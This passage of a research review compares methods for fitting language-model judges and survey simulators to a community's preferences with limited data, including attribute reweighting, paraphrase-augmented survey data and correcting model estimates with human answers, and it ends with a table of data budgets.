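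A community can also keep a judge's observations about texts and change only how much each one counts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language-model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The study excluded two judges that were too sensitive to the order of the responses. Among the other 19, judges that preferred different responses overall still agreed on individual attributes 85.9% of the time. For example, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, but all of them found answer B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found answer A more insightful.

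The method, called reweighting, fits a weight for each attribute to a set of preference labels. In a simplified version, let dᵢ be 1 if the judge finds more of attribute i in response A and −1 if it finds more in B. The predicted probability that people prefer A is

σ( b + Σ wᵢ × dᵢ ),

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry loss and b is a constant. Take b as 0 and suppose only two attributes matter in the workout example. With a weight of 0.9 on insight and 0.4 on specificity, the probability for A is σ(0.5), or 62%. If a community's labels change the weights to 0.3 and 0.9, the probability drops to σ(−0.6), or 35%, although the judge's view of each attribute is the same.

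Cao and colleagues compared reweighting with SFT of a LoRA adapter. The next table shows the percentage of new pairs on which each judge agreed with the labels. The headings give the number of labels used from each of 17 datasets, and "all" averages about 2,100 per dataset.

| Judge | Unadapted | Reweighting, 32 | Reweighting, 256 | SFT, 256 | Reweighting, all | SFT, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
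| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges, and fine-tuning left two of them worse than before. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can also change what a judge detects in a text, but needs more labels to do so. With only 32 labels, reweighting made two judges slightly worse. In a separate test with nine judges and three datasets, the gains flattened after 128 to 256 labels.

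Reweighting needs fewer labels but more computation. The judge compares each pair on 87 attributes in both orders, which takes 174 calls to the model. With only six attributes, the gain for Qwen3.5-4B was 4.8 points, compared with 5.7 for the full set. But the team chose those six using all the training labels, so this doesn't show that a community with few labels could find the right ones.

The labels came from general human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers, not from a named community. Reweighting also assumes that the community sees the attributes much as the judge does. When judges disagreed overall, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. If a forum's members and a judge disagree about what counts as disrespectful, changing the weight on respect won't resolve that disagreement.

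### Rewording a few dozen survey questions

Developers can also turn a small survey into a larger training set by rewording its questions. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) started with 50 questions from the World Values Survey and the average answers of nine cultures. GPT-4 reworded the questions, and the team kept five sentence patterns for each one. They then replaced words with synonyms to make two versions of each pattern, 500 in total. A filter removed versions whose meaning differed too much from the original question, and each culture's answer to that question was used for all its versions.

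The team trained a separate copy of GPT-3.5 for each culture, for $6 each, and tested the copies on 59 sets of texts labeled for offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar problems. The copies' average F1 score was 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5's. Training on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Results improved on most tasks as the team added up to 500 reworded examples, but declined on all tasks with 1,000.

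The 500 examples still contain only 50 opinions per culture. Rewording can also change what an answer means. In one published example, a question about making one's parents proud becomes one about the hope "to bring vanity to my parents". Such changes seem unusual, since 50 human raters scored a sample of rewordings 4.6 out of 5 on average for similarity to the originals.

Part of the gain may come from clearer answers. In Li and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 often responded with calls for respect or requests for context instead of a verdict, while the tuned models answered directly. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained adapters on CultureLLM's survey-based data, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B became worse at identifying offensive texts, but its invalid answers fell from 21% to 11%. CultureLLM's gains with GPT-3.5 may therefore not carry over to models that already follow instructions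 well.

### Using human answers to correct a model

A small set of human answers can correct a model's estimate instead of training the model. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had models predict the answers of thousands of survey participants, then used the real answers of 100 people to correct the average. The corrected estimate is

λM + (H − λm),

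where M is the model's average prediction for the people who were not asked, H is the average human answer, and m is the model's average prediction for the people who gave those answers. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model counts. Suppose 100 people average 3.5 on a four-point scale, while the model predicts 3.1 for them and 3.0 for everyone else. With λ at 1, the estimate is 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4. With λ at 0, it is just the human average of 3.5.

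The team tested three questions, about food eaten in a day, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, models trained on SubPOP were off by an average of 86%. Much of this error came from the food question, which measured calories and had little in common with SubPOP's opinion questions. But the models were also off by 45% on living standards and 33% on the Supreme Court. In these tests, the models had to answer as particular individuals, but they had been trained on SubPOP to predict the answers of groups. Correction with 100 human answers reduced the average error to 3.5%.

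Most of that accuracy came from the human answers. The values of λ that gave the most precise estimates averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. Across the training and prompting methods, the corrected estimates were as precise as estimates from 101 to 114 human answers alone. The models added as much precision as 1 to 14 extra respondents would have.

Krsteski and colleagues had 1,000 human answers to the food question and got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) uses measured scaling trends to choose this split. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) divides a budget among survey questions according to how hard the model's errors are to correct, rather than how large they are. A few human answers are enough to correct a model that always overestimates by half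 a point, but correcting the average takes many more if the model's errors vary unpredictably from person to person.

This approach has limited use for a judge because it corrects averages and leaves each prediction unchanged. It could help a forum estimate what share of its posts members would reject, but not decide which posts to remove. For a model that must answer new questions, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using the available answers for fine-tuning. An overall correction can also make estimates worse for some groups. On the food question, it reduced the error for six of the seven groups tested but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

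### Data budgets compared

The table lists these budgets alongside two much larger collections of community text and votes. The results come from different tasks and measures, so they aren't a ranking of the methods.

| Study | Data from the group or person | Data from others | Result | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | About 4 choices | About 2,500 choices by 643 people | 71.0% accuracy, against 61.0% for an ordinary reward model | Judging |
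| Zhao and colleagues, GPO | Group shares for 15 questions | About 500 questions from each of 9 to 18 groups | Alignment score of 0.92 to 0.95 | Opinion prediction |
| *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* | 20 comparisons per simulated juror | Six scoring functions known in advance | 86% to 91% of pairs in the right order | Judging |
| Li and colleagues, CultureLLM | 50 average answers, reworded into 500 more examples | None | F1 score 8.1% above GPT-3.5's | Judging |
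| Krsteski and colleagues | 100 people's answers to one question | SubPOP, earlier survey answers or none | As precise as 101 to 114 answers without a model | Opinion prediction |
| Cao and colleagues, JudgeProfile | 256 labels per dataset | None | Gain of 1.7 to 4.1 points from reweighting | Judging |
| Cao and colleagues, JudgeProfile | About 2,100 labels per dataset | None | Gain of 3.5 to 5.7 points from reweighting, 1.6 to 9.2 from fine-tuning | Judging |
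| Suh and colleagues, a quarter of SubPOP | About 800 questions | The same amount from each of 21 other groups | 72% to 78% of the full improvement | Opinion prediction |
| Suh and colleagues, all of SubPOP | 3,229 questions | The same amount from each of 21 other groups | Distance reduced by 32% to 40% | Opinion prediction |
| Jiang and colleagues, partisan tweets | 4.76 million tweets per party | None | At best about 29 of 30 items right, against 28 for keyword search | Text generation, used to predict opinions |
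| Kumar and colleagues, Reddit votes | 1.37 million comment pairs across 187 forums | Other forums on the same topic | Gain of 0.1 to 1.2 points from the forum's name | Judging |
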